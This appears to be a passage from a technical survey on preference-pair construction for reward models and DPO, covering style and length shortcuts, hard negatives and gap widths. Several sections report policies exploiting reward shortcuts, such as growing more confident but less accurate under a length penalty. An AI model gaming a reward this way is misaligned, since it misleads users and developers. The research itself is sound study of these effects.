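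Reward models also respond to signs of which language model wrote an answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under a typical other model, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each of the five reward models had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for particular language models. Some of this may reflect real differences in quality, since the study didn't hold content fixed. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models favour answers from the language model they were built on, and that training on Tülu's preference data strengthened the preference for Tülu's answers.

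The most direct evidence on constructed pairs comes from training policies to resist jailbreaks. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built preference pairs for 10,000 safety prompts in several ways and used DPO to train policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters on them. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer after training, so lower is better.

| How the pair was made | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
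|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer over the policy's own | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| A larger model's answer over the policy's own | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| Best and worst from 11 models, by a reward model | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| Best and worst of the policy's own answers, by a reward model | 16% | 3% | 29% |

When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers with hardly any overlap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policies learned GPT-4o's style rather than safety. Performance on general benchmarks barely differed between the methods, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

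Style may be only part of the explanation. In the first two rows, training always lowers the probability of the policy's own answer, even when that answer is a proper refusal. Using the reward model in the last row avoids this mistake but means relying on a judge again.

### Matching the surface

Developers can try to remove shortcuts before training. RLCD does this by matching its prompts, and minimal edits do it by leaving most of an answer unchanged. Matching length or format doesn't require a judge, but it covers only the differences that developers thought of.

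Wang and colleagues used pairs in which a human-preferred answer from an existing dataset ranked above the policy's own, and tried three ways of matching the two answers. Before matching, 51 per cent of attacks succeeded. The figure was 49 per cent after they equalised average length, 60 per cent after they removed stray formatting, and 53 per cent after they kept only pairs with equally relevant answers. With 100 test requests, each of these changes could be noise.

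Developers can easily check how much of a shortcut remains. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark with constructed pairs, trained classifiers on stylistic cues alone, and none could tell chosen answers from rejected ones more than 65 per cent of the time. Reward models also kept their preferences when the answers were paraphrased. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar check for production chat models, in which developers compare length, formatting and emoji use between chosen and rejected answers. If a style-only classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, the reward model will probably learn the same cues.

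### Adding ties

Another remedy is to add pairs that differ in style but not in quality, and to label them as ties. The loss for a tie is

loss = −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. It is smallest when Δ is zero. In the two-feature example, a tie between notes that differ only in style pushes the style weight towards zero and leaves the quality weight alone.

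Real answers that differ only in style are hard to make, because a paraphrase can lose a fact or make an argument clearer, which makes it wrong to label the pair a tie. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) avoids rewriting by showing the reward model both answers under an unrelated question. Two boiler notes are equally useless as replies to a question about baking bread, so any difference in their scores must come from something other than how well they answer it.

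These ties need neither a judge nor a rewriting model. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, adding them to the other training data gave the best average on RewardBench, and every kind of tie they tried was better than none. Liu, Xiong and colleagues used similar ties and found little benefit. Leaving them out lowered their policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 52.5 to 51.7 per cent but raised its score on MT-Bench from 8.31 to 8.44. A reward model trained on these ties might, however, learn to ignore style only when both answers are off topic.

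### Counterfactual answers

Counterfactual augmentation adds pairs that break the usual link between style and quality. Liu, Xiong and colleagues build these pairs from existing answers by ranking each prompt's own answers above answers to other prompts. The landlord's plain note about the boiler then beats a long, well-formatted answer about tax returns. Some of the off-topic answers are ones people had preferred for their original prompts, so polish no longer predicts the winner. The method is a cruder version of the altered instructions in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, where the label also follows from how the pair is built.

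Most of the new pairs were too easy, so the team kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's prediction was off by at least 0.2. Adding these expanded the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million examples. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. Accuracy on the hard chat comparisons rose from 51.5 to 65.6 per cent, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent. Policies trained with the new reward model wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 for the old one. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the approach effective.

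The team then planted a shortcut to see whether the method would remove it, putting "Sure, here is the response:" before a tenth of the chosen answers. They trained both kinds of reward model again and had them pick the best of 8 or 64 answers. The one trained with off-topic answers picked answers with the phrase less often. But a model that has read the prompt can easily reject an off-topic answer. These pairs teach it to check relevance, and they contain no direct information about which of two relevant answers is better.

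Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, addresses this with edited answers. A language model identifies the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. Crome adds the resulting pairs and the ties to the original data. The table compares Bradley–Terry reward models that Srivastava and colleagues built from Gemma 2 9B and tested on RewardBench.

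| Training data | Average | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| With answers from other prompts (RRM) | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| With edited answers and ties (Crome) | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Crome gained most on safety and did worse than RRM on hard chat. RRM's loss on reasoning did not recur here, so it may have depended on the original training data. Crome needs a language model to name the qualities, rewrite the answers and verify the results, which reduces the savings from constructed pairs. In a separate comparison, Crome still outperformed RRM when a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, rewrote the answers.

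Bharadwaj and colleagues target known shortcuts by taking pairs in which neither answer has the unwanted feature and asking GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. The new pair keeps the original label, so nobody has to judge it. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent on average, with a drop of 22.8 points for vagueness. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for list formatting, because people often prefer lists and the training had biased the models against them. The new pairs also introduce another shortcut, since GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answer.

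A developer can also keep the data and change how much each pair counts. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) alters answers during training without changing their meaning, then gives less weight to pairs whose score difference shifts a lot. This improved robustness, but if every constructed pair has the same shortcut, reducing their weight leaves little to learn from.

### Length control and the next shortcut

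Developers correct for length more often than for any other shortcut, and they can overcorrect. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a long correct answer. An older model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove that preference, were biased against long answers and sometimes chose a wrong answer over a long correct one.

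For their own correction, they average the difference in the reward model's internal state between long and concise correct answers, then remove that direction before the model computes a score. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to a prompt, the average correlation between length and reward fell in magnitude from 0.10 to 0.04, with little loss of accuracy. The only judge this correction needs is a program that checks the mathematics. The same technique could not remove sycophancy without also making the models less willing to agree with users who were right.

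Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. Suppose each chosen note is 1 unit better in quality, 3 units longer and 2 units more confident than the rejected one, and training gives these features weights in the ratio 1:3:2. If the developer deletes the length term, confidence still counts twice as much as quality, so a note that is 1 unit better but 0.6 units less confident than another scores lower.

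Lamparth, Fein and colleagues observed a similar effect in reinforcement learning (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a length penalty, which cut its average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. A likely reason is that hedging takes extra words and reward models already tend to give it lower scores.

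They also retested a published correction that adjusts rewards for length. Across all prompts together, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy's answers compete with other answers to the same prompt. When compared that way on general prompts, all four of the newer reward models penalised length after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before. *HARVE* (2026) uses a few matched examples to remove several unwanted directions from a reward model at once, and reports better robustness in eight models. This may leave fewer shortcuts to switch to, but the method can remove only those that appear in its examples.

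Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even for someone who knows the true quality of every answer in the set. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different starting models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the results. Measuring correctness on open-ended tasks requires a judge, so a developer who built pairs to avoid paying for one will still need one for this test.

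## What do hard and easy negatives in contrastive learning suggest?

Matching two answers in length, format and tone removes shortcuts, but it can make the rejected answer harder to tell from the chosen one. Researchers have studied how hard such examples should be for over a decade in contrastive learning, which trains a model to turn each image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a position in space. Training moves matching items, such as a question and a passage that answers it, closer together and moves non-matching items (negatives) further apart. A hard negative closely resembles the right item, while an easy one has little in common with it.

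### How much each negative contributes

Many contrastive methods use a loss called InfoNCE. If the matching passage has similarity s₊ to the question and the negatives have similarities s₁, s₂ and so on, the loss is

loss = −log [ e^(s₊/τ) / ( e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(sᵢ/τ) ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model picks the matching passage out of the set. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity changes that probability. With a single negative, the formula becomes −log σ((s₊ − s₁)/τ), which is the Bradley–Terry loss with similarities in place of rewards.

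The derivative of the loss with respect to sᵢ shows how hard training pushes a negative away:

∂loss/∂sᵢ = wᵢ/τ, where wᵢ = e^(sᵢ/τ) / ( e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(sⱼ/τ) )

The softmax weight wᵢ is the probability that the model picks this negative by mistake. Suppose a tenant searches for the date of the boiler repair, and τ is 0.1:

| Passage | Similarity | Softmax weight | Share of the push on negatives |
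|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord's note about Thursday (match) | 0.8 | 0.721 | – |
| A note about a boiler repair in another building | 0.7 | 0.265 | 95.2% |
| A note about borrowing heaters | 0.4 | 0.013 | 4.7% |
| A page about tax returns | 0.0 | 0.0002 | 0.1% |

About 1,100 tax pages would be needed to match the push from the one note about the other building. Once a model can tell boilers from taxes, it learns almost nothing from easy negatives such as these. Raising the temperature to 0.2 spreads the push more evenly and lowers the hard negative's share to 80 per cent.

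### Faces and photographs

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, found that negatives can also be too hard. They trained a face recognition network on triplets of photographs: an anchor, another photograph of the same person, and a photograph of someone else. The loss for one triplet is

loss = max(0, d₊ − d₋ + 0.2)

where d₊ and d₋ are the squared distances from the anchor to the matching and non-matching faces. Suppose d₊ is 0.5. A negative at 0.9 gives a loss of zero, so the network learns nothing from it. A negative at 0.3 is closer than the match and gives a loss of 0.4.

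Choosing the hardest negatives early in training could make the network collapse and give every face the same embedding. In a collapsed network both distances are zero, so every triplet has a loss of 0.2. Collapse therefore lowers the loss if all the training triplets start above 0.2. Schroff and colleagues avoided this by choosing semi-hard negatives, which are farther away than the match but by less than the margin of 0.2. With the match at 0.5 and the negative at 0.6, the loss is 0.1, and collapse would raise it to 0.2. They also searched for hard negatives only within batches of about 1,800 faces, because the hardest negatives in the whole collection would include many mislabelled and badly photographed faces.

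In *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?*, Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020) measured which negatives mattered for training. They used MoCo v2, which trains a network to match two altered copies of one photograph and distinguish them from a large pool of other photographs, the negatives. For each photograph, they sorted the negatives by their similarity to it and trained on only part of the range. They then tested how well the resulting embeddings could classify images.

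Training on only the hardest 5 per cent of negatives lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Training on only the next 5 per cent lowered it by 15 points, and training on only the 5 per cent after that lowered it by 47. Training on all of the easiest 95 per cent left accuracy about 5 points below normal.

But the very hardest negatives did some harm. At a temperature of 0.07, removing the hardest 0.1 per cent raised accuracy from 64.8 to 66.3 per cent. Many of these were false negatives, meaning items marked as wrong that are actually right, such as a second photograph of the same breed of dog. When Cai and colleagues removed only the false negatives from this group, accuracy rose to 66.4 per cent. When they removed only the true negatives, it fell to 63.7 per cent. The harm therefore came from wrong labels, and correctly labelled negatives were useful even among the hardest 0.1 per cent.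 At the usual temperature of 0.2, which gives the hardest negatives less weight, all these effects were much smaller.

In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) gave each negative an extra weight proportional to e^(βs), where s is its similarity to the anchor and a larger β favours harder negatives. They had no class labels, so they assumed a fixed share of the negatives were false. They estimated the false negatives' contribution from altered copies of the anchor and subtracted it from the loss.

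Favouring hard negatives while correcting for false ones raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the image dataset STL10 and by 3 points on CIFAR100, compared with treating all negatives alike. The correction alone accounted for part of this gain, but the full method beat it by 3.2 points on STL10 and 1.9 on CIFAR100. The full method also reached the ordinary method's final accuracy on STL10 in 60 passes through the data instead of 400. On CIFAR10, an easier dataset, the benefit was small and disappeared when there were many negatives.

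Raising β further did not always help. But when Robinson and colleagues used class labels to make the correction accurate, accuracy kept rising with β until it levelled off. How hard the negatives should be therefore depended on how well the method handled false negatives.

### Search results wrongly marked as wrong

False negatives are a bigger problem in text retrieval, where a model has to find the right passage among millions. MS MARCO, a common training set built from Bing searches, has 8.8 million passages, but people have marked an average of only about 1.1 per question as relevant. Developers usually treat the rest as irrelevant.

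In passage retrieval, random negatives are nearly always too easy. If 100 passages are hard for a question, a random draw picks one of them about once in 88,000 tries. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues confirmed in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (2020) that the negatives in ordinary training batches had no overlap with the 100 negatives their model scored highest. The resulting updates were close to zero.

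Their method, ANCE, uses the model being trained to search the whole collection and samples negatives from the top 200 results. It repeats the search as the model improves. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which scores a question 1 if the first relevant passage is ranked first, ½ if it is second, and so on, and 0 if it is below tenth. After the same preliminary training, the model scored 0.280 with random negatives and 0.330 with ANCE.

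Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, got the opposite result with unfiltered hard negatives. On the same measure and dataset, their model scored 0.333 with random negatives and 0.260 with hard ones. They read the top results for 100 questions and found that about 70 per cent of the passages not marked as relevant were actually relevant. If the note about the other building in the example had answered the tenant's question, 95 per cent of the push would have been against a correct answer.

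Qu and colleagues then filtered the negatives with a cross-encoder, a slower model that reads the question and passage together. They kept a passage as a negative only if the cross-encoder gave it less than a 10 per cent chance of being relevant. The score rose to 0.364, so hard negatives worked better than random ones once most of the false negatives had been removed.

Unfiltered hard negatives can help, as ANCE had already shown. *Condenser* (2021) also reported gains from them and suggested that a better retriever finds better negatives. In *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* (2020), however, models trained only on hard negatives could not beat models trained on random ones. The models trained on hard negatives relied on features other than text and were worse at matching words. This resembles the coverage problem in preference data, except that here the missing comparisons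 were the easy ones.

Filtering with a margin takes less work than checking each passage. *NV-Embed* (2024) describes a rule from the earlier NV-Retriever system, which keeps a negative only if it scores below 95 per cent of the matching passage's score. If the match scores 0.80, the limit is 0.76, so the note about the other building, at 0.70, stays in. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) still uses this rule to train models that search images of pages. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes a related method, SimANS, which samples moderately difficult negatives that rank near the match.

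### Relabelling with language models

A margin can't distinguish a relevant passage from an irrelevant one with the same score, so researchers have started using language models to check relevance. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini to look for false negatives in seven datasets and GPT-4o to check the results. GPT-4o labelled at least one passage as a false negative in 326,301 of 485,823 training examples from MS MARCO. Thakur and colleagues then either deleted these passages or relabelled them as relevant.

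*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces GPT-4o with open models from the Qwen3 family. A model first copies out the part of each passage that answers the question, if there is one, and then ranks these extracts. Passages that rank above the original match become additional matches. Those that rank below it but contain some of the answer are dropped, so only passages with no answer remain as negatives.

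Both teams trained the same small retriever, E5-base, and tested it on the BEIR benchmark. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant results come nearer the top.

| Treatment of the hard negatives | Average on 16 BEIR datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 0.508 |
| Margin rule (95 per cent) | 0.511 |
| Delete false negatives found by GPT-4o | 0.511 |
| Relabel them as relevant | 0.515 |
| Relabel or drop, judged by Qwen3-32B | 0.521 |
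| Relabel or drop, judged by Qwen3-8B | 0.501 |

The gains are small, and the last row shows that using a weak judge can give worse results than using none. Out of ten hard negatives per question, Qwen3-8B relabelled 3.1 and dropped 3.9 on average, while Qwen3-32B relabelled 1.6 and dropped 2.2. The smaller model probably removed many good negatives and relabelled irrelevant passages as relevant. It also agreed less with people, with a kappa of 0.312 against 0.373 for the larger model.

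Even GPT-4o reached only 0.390 in Thakur and colleagues' check. In one case, the question was which of two named magazines was about food, and GPT-4o accepted passages about other food magazines. Deleting false negatives helped less than relabelling them, so much of the benefit seems to come from training on more right answers.

### Does the comparison hold for preference pairs?

A false negative corresponds to a close preference pair with the wrong label. In both cases, mistakes are most common among the examples that look most useful. The loss makes this worse, because an example that contradicts the model's current scores gets a large weight whether its label is right or wrong. For either problem, a developer can use a better judge, as Qu and colleagues did with the cross-encoder, or keep a margin between the two items, as a deliberate quality gap does.

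However, the margins differ greatly. The 95 per cent rule removes only the candidates closest to the match and keeps the hardest of the rest. Pairing Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-0.6B, or the best of 64 samples with the worst, leaves almost only easy cases. Retrieval developers would try a much narrower gap first.

But in contrastive learning, a negative is wrong because it belongs to a different category. Photographs of two different people can look almost identical, and the label is still certain. In a preference pair, the rejected answer is only worse than the chosen one, so the label becomes less meaningful as the difference in quality shrinks. The two good boiler notes differ only in whether the apology comes first, so there may be no correct label for even a perfect judge to find.

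The closest equivalent of a true hard negative is therefore an answer that resembles the chosen one but is clearly worse, such as the note that says Saturday instead of Thursday. The results on hard negatives support making pairs like this one much more than they support labelling pairs of equally good answers.

The number of negatives matters too. A contrastive model often compares one match with hundreds or thousands of negatives at once, and the softmax automatically gives the hard ones more weight, so easy negatives waste little except computing time. A preference pair has only one rejected answer, so if that answer is easy, the model learns almost nothing from the pair. In the search example, the tax page would have a weight of 0.0003 as the only negative, compared with 0.27 for the note about the other building.

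A wrong label can also do more damage in a preference pair than in a contrastive batch. If a batch contains a false negative, training pushes away one good passage but still pulls the real match closer, whereas training on a reversed pair raises the worse answer and lowers the better one.

These comparisons apply most directly to reward models, which score texts that already exist. Similarly, a retriever can lower a passage's score without changing its text. DPO weights pairs similarly to InfoNCE, but it also changes how likely the policy is to write each answer. If the rejected answer is nearly as good as the chosen one, DPO lowers the probability of an answer the policy should be able to write. This may have happened when Geng and colleagues paired Qwen 2.5 72B with the 32B model.

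### Hard rejected answers in preference training

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, applied hard negatives to preference training directly. Their method, Hard Preference Sampling, starts from a loss with the same form as InfoNCE. The best answer to a prompt is the match, the other answers are the negatives, and DPO's log ratio takes the place of similarity. To save computation, the method draws only one rejected answer per prompt at each step, with probability

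q(y) = e^(γ r(y)) / Σ e^(γ r(y′))

where r is a score from an existing reward model and the sum runs over all the rejected answers. Suppose three rejected answers score 2, 1 and 0. With γ at 5, the method picks the answer that scores 2 more than 99 per cent of the time. With γ at −5, it picks the answer that scores 0 equally often. Zou and colleagues raised γ from −5 to 5 over the course of training, so the policy saw easy rejected answers first and hard ones later.

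They generated 100 answers to each prompt from two datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The paper describes its ordinary DPO baseline as using the most and least preferred answers, so this is a rare comparison between hard rejected answers and the widest available quality gap.

On HH-RLHF, the margin between chosen and rejected answers in the policy's own log ratios was 0.349 with ordinary DPO and 2.723 with the new method. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign of less harmful output, but training widens that margin, and it doesn't measure what the policy writes. A separate reward model scored the two policies' answers almost identically (0.431 for ordinary DPO and 0.430 for the new method), and on PKU-SafeRLHF it scored the new method slightly lower (0.407 against 0.417). When Zou and colleagues tried the sampling with four other preference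 losses, the reward changed by at most 0.004 in tests on the dataset used for training and by at most 0.014 in tests on the other dataset.

Other evaluations were more favourable. Twenty people rated answers to 30 prompts on a five-point scale, giving the new method an average of 3.93 and ordinary DPO 3.82. On HH-RLHF, the language model Qwen2.5-72B rated the new method's answers better in 58.7 per cent of comparisons and ordinary DPO's better in 13.6 per cent, with the rest tied. Such a large advantage is hard to reconcile with the flat reward scores. The method may produce somewhat better answers, but there is only weak evidence that hard rejected answers caused any improvement, because the schedule favoured easy ones for the first half of training.

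It is also unclear whether training should start with easy or hard negatives. ANCE, like Hard Preference Sampling, starts with easier ones, but Robinson and colleagues found that gradually reducing the emphasis on hard negatives made their method less sensitive to how strong that emphasis was at the start. According to Zou and colleagues, another preference method, LiPO-λ, gives more weight to pairs with wider gaps.

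Favouring hard rejected answers more strongly would also make the labels less reliable. With 100 answers per prompt and a very large γ, the method would nearly always pair the highest-scoring answer with the second-highest. If the reward model were as noisy as the judge in Yang and colleagues' simple model, only about 60 per cent of those labels would be right. A developer could exclude the closest answers, as retrieval systems do. The limit would have to be a minimum difference in score rather than a percentage, because only differences between rewards matter.

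## How wide should the gap be when pairs train the policy directly?

DPO has no separate reward model, so each preference pair directly changes the probabilities of the policy's own answers. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

gradient = −β σ(−m) [ ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) ]

where ∇ is the direction in which each log-probability rises fastest, and m is the policy's implicit margin:

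m = β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so every pair begins with a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5, however wide its quality gap. The weight falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and to 0.05 at a margin of 3. If training on other pairs makes this pair's margin negative, as may happen when its label is wrong, its weight rises towards 1.

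The weight never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing apart answers that the policy has already separated. With β at 0.01, a common setting, a margin of 3 requires the log-ratio between the two answers to shift by 300. If both answers are 300 tokens long and share the shift equally, the chosen tokens have to become about 1.65 times as likely on average, and the rejected tokens less likely by the same factor. An easy pair can therefore change the policy a great deal before its weight becomes small.

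### When both answers become less likely

Training can reduce the DPO loss while making the chosen answer less likely. Suppose β is 0.1, the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 5, and that of the rejected answer falls by 25. The margin is then 2, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13. The lost probability has to go to other answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that those other answers can be worse than either answer in the pair.

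In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on a single prompt with two one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

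The cause is partly geometric. A language model scores a possible next word z by multiplying its internal state by a vector W_z for that word. DPO moves the state in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected, so the log-probability of z changes in proportion to

⟨W_z, W_chosen − W_rejected⟩

plus a term that is the same for every word. As an invented example, let the first number in each vector stand for negative meaning and the second for emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.2, −1), which gives −1.24 for "Never", −0.2 for "No" and +0.2 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", as the developer intended, but "Yes" gains on both. The negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share has cancelled in the subtraction.

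This result conflicts with a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO doesn't change the probability of an answer absent from the data. The pair contained "No" and "Never", but not "Yes". The theorem can't hold for a real language model, because all the model's answers share the same parameters.

Razin and colleagues found the same effect in safety training. They sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and marked refusals as better than compliance. The model already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals in over 70 per cent of the pairs. In those cases, a reward model picked the better one. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. For Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

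To find the pairs responsible, they derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. Let H₊ be the sum of these states over the tokens of the chosen answer and H₋ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖²

They trained models on groups of 512 ordinary preference pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in groups with low scores. In the safety data, keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented the fall in refusals, but raised them less.

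This similarity isn't the same as a narrow quality gap, since two boiler notes can be equally good and still differ in every sentence. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, so a pair that differs only in "Thursday" and "Saturday" won't necessarily cause it. Razin and colleagues also think displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where the probability may go to answers as good as the chosen one. The loss alone doesn't reveal displacement, but a developer can watch for it by tracking the log-probability of the chosen answers during training.

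### Twenty-one ways to pair a policy's own answers

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, made the most systematic comparison of gap widths. They sampled 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. For each prompt they computed the mean score μ and the standard deviation σ, then took seven answers: the best, the worst, and those with scores closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings and used DPO to train four models, two versions of Llama 3 8B and two of Mistral 7B, separately on each dataset, which gave 84 policies.

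Pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. It raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.75 to 48.18 per cent. The usual recipe, pairing the best of five samples with the worst, gave 45.23 per cent. Pairing the best of all 200 samples with the worst gave 43.11 per cent, so the extra samples made the usual recipe worse. The narrow pairing of μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave 34.63 per cent.

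Xiao and colleagues repeated 11 of the pairings for this model with 400 samples per prompt. The table orders them by gap width, assuming that the scores are normally distributed, so the best and worst of 400 lie about three standard deviations from the mean.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Approximate gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | μ + 2σ | 1σ | 28.4% |
| μ + 2σ | μ + σ | 1σ | 35.2% |
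| Best | μ + σ | 2σ | 42.3% |
| μ + 2σ | μ | 2σ | 46.8% |
| Best | μ | 3σ | 48.2% |
| μ + 2σ | μ − σ | 3σ | 48.4% |
| Best | μ − σ | 4σ | 48.3% |
| μ + 2σ | μ − 2σ | 4σ | 50.7% |
| Best | μ − 2σ | 5σ | 49.1% |
| μ + 2σ | Worst | 5σ | 39.4% |
| Best | Worst | 6σ | 42.0% |

Performance rises steeply until the gap reaches about three standard deviations, then stays nearly flat. It falls again only when the rejected answer is the worst of all the samples. Two pairings with gaps of about five standard deviations differ by ten percentage points in performance, so the drop seems to come from using the worst answer rather than from the width of the gap.

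Best-versus-worst pairs also produced the lowest training loss. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, and argue that a very wide reward gap saturates the sigmoid in the loss and leaves little to learn. But the sigmoid in the DPO loss contains the policy's implicit margin, not the reward model's scores, and that margin starts at zero for every pair. A more likely explanation is that the worst of several hundred answers often has an unusual and obvious fault, such as endless repetition. The policy can then reduce the loss by learning to avoid a fault that its answers hardly ever have. At the other extreme, the loss barely fell when the best answer was paired with one at μ + 2σ, so the policy could hardly tell those answers apart.

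From these results Xiao and colleagues derive a simple rule:

1. Sample n answers and choose the one with the highest score.
2. Pick five of the samples at random and reject the one with the lowest score.

They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. In a normal distribution it is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but the table suggests this makes little difference. With n at 200, the expected gap is 3.9 standard deviations, close to the 4 between μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ.

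As n grew from 5 to 200, the rule gave steady gains for all four models, except for a slight drop at the end for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The gains also appeared with a second reward model, Skywork, before levelling off. However, they are modest for the number of samples required. A different team had reported 48.2 per cent for the same Llama model with ordinary best-and-worst-of-five DPO, while 400 samples and a rejected answer near μ − 2σ gave 49.1. The two teams' scores with the ordinary method differ by about as much as the improvement that Xiao and colleagues measured at 200 samples.

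### The gap or the quality of the chosen answer?

A wider gap usually also means a better chosen answer, so a study has to vary the two separately. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* did this with Tülu-3-8B-SFT as the policy. The Skywork reward model ranked five answers to each prompt, most of them from other models. On UltraFeedback prompts, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 36.5 per cent when the best answer was chosen and the worst rejected, and 33.6 per cent when the second best was rejected instead. When the worst answer was kept as the rejected one, the win rate fell to 25.8 per cent as the chosen answer got worse.

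The second of these comparisons changes both the gap and the chosen answer, so the study also built matched datasets. With identical chosen answers, widening the average gap from 1.34 to 4.51 Skywork points raised the win rate by only 0.8 percentage points, and widening it from 1.92 to 3.54 in a better set raised the win rate by 1.4. With the gap held roughly constant, better chosen answers raised the win rate by 7.1 and 8.7 percentage points. Each extra point of chosen quality therefore raised the win rate by between 2.3 and 4 percentage points, while each extra point of gap raised it by less than 0.9.

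The rejected answer mattered much more in Xiao and colleagues' study because their policy wrote both answers in every pair. A policy has less to imitate in its own answers, so the contrast between them matters more. In the other study, many answers came from models that the policy could learn from by imitation. Fine-tuning on the best answers alone raised its win rate from 12.7 to 35.8 per cent, and DPO with those as the chosen answers and fresh samples from the policy as the rejected ones reached 37.6 per cent. Imitation can supply most of the improvement when the chosen answers are far better than anything the policy normally writes.

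This would also explain why Geng and colleagues' policy improved on chosen answers no better than its own. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that a policy can't be expected to become much better than its chosen answers. But its own formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss allows this:

π_DPO(y) ∝ [ π_chosen(y) / π_rejected(y) ]^(1/β) × π_ref(y)

Suppose 60 per cent of the chosen boiler notes give the new date, compared with 40 per cent of the rejected notes and of the policy's own. If β is 1, the trained policy gives the date 60 per cent of the time, as the chosen notes do. If β is 0.1, the ratio of the chosen rate to the rejected rate is raised to the tenth power, and the policy gives the date more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Real training stops long before this point, but a small β lets the policy go well beyond its chosen answers.

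### When wide gaps did harm

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, trained the same Tülu model and found that wide gaps hurt. They collected answers from 17 models, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score them from 0 to 9, and sorted the pairs by the difference in score. Across six benchmarks, training on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 points gave an average score 1.29 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.42 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of 4 or more. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, moderate gaps beat narrow ones by only 0.2 points but wide ones by 11.8.

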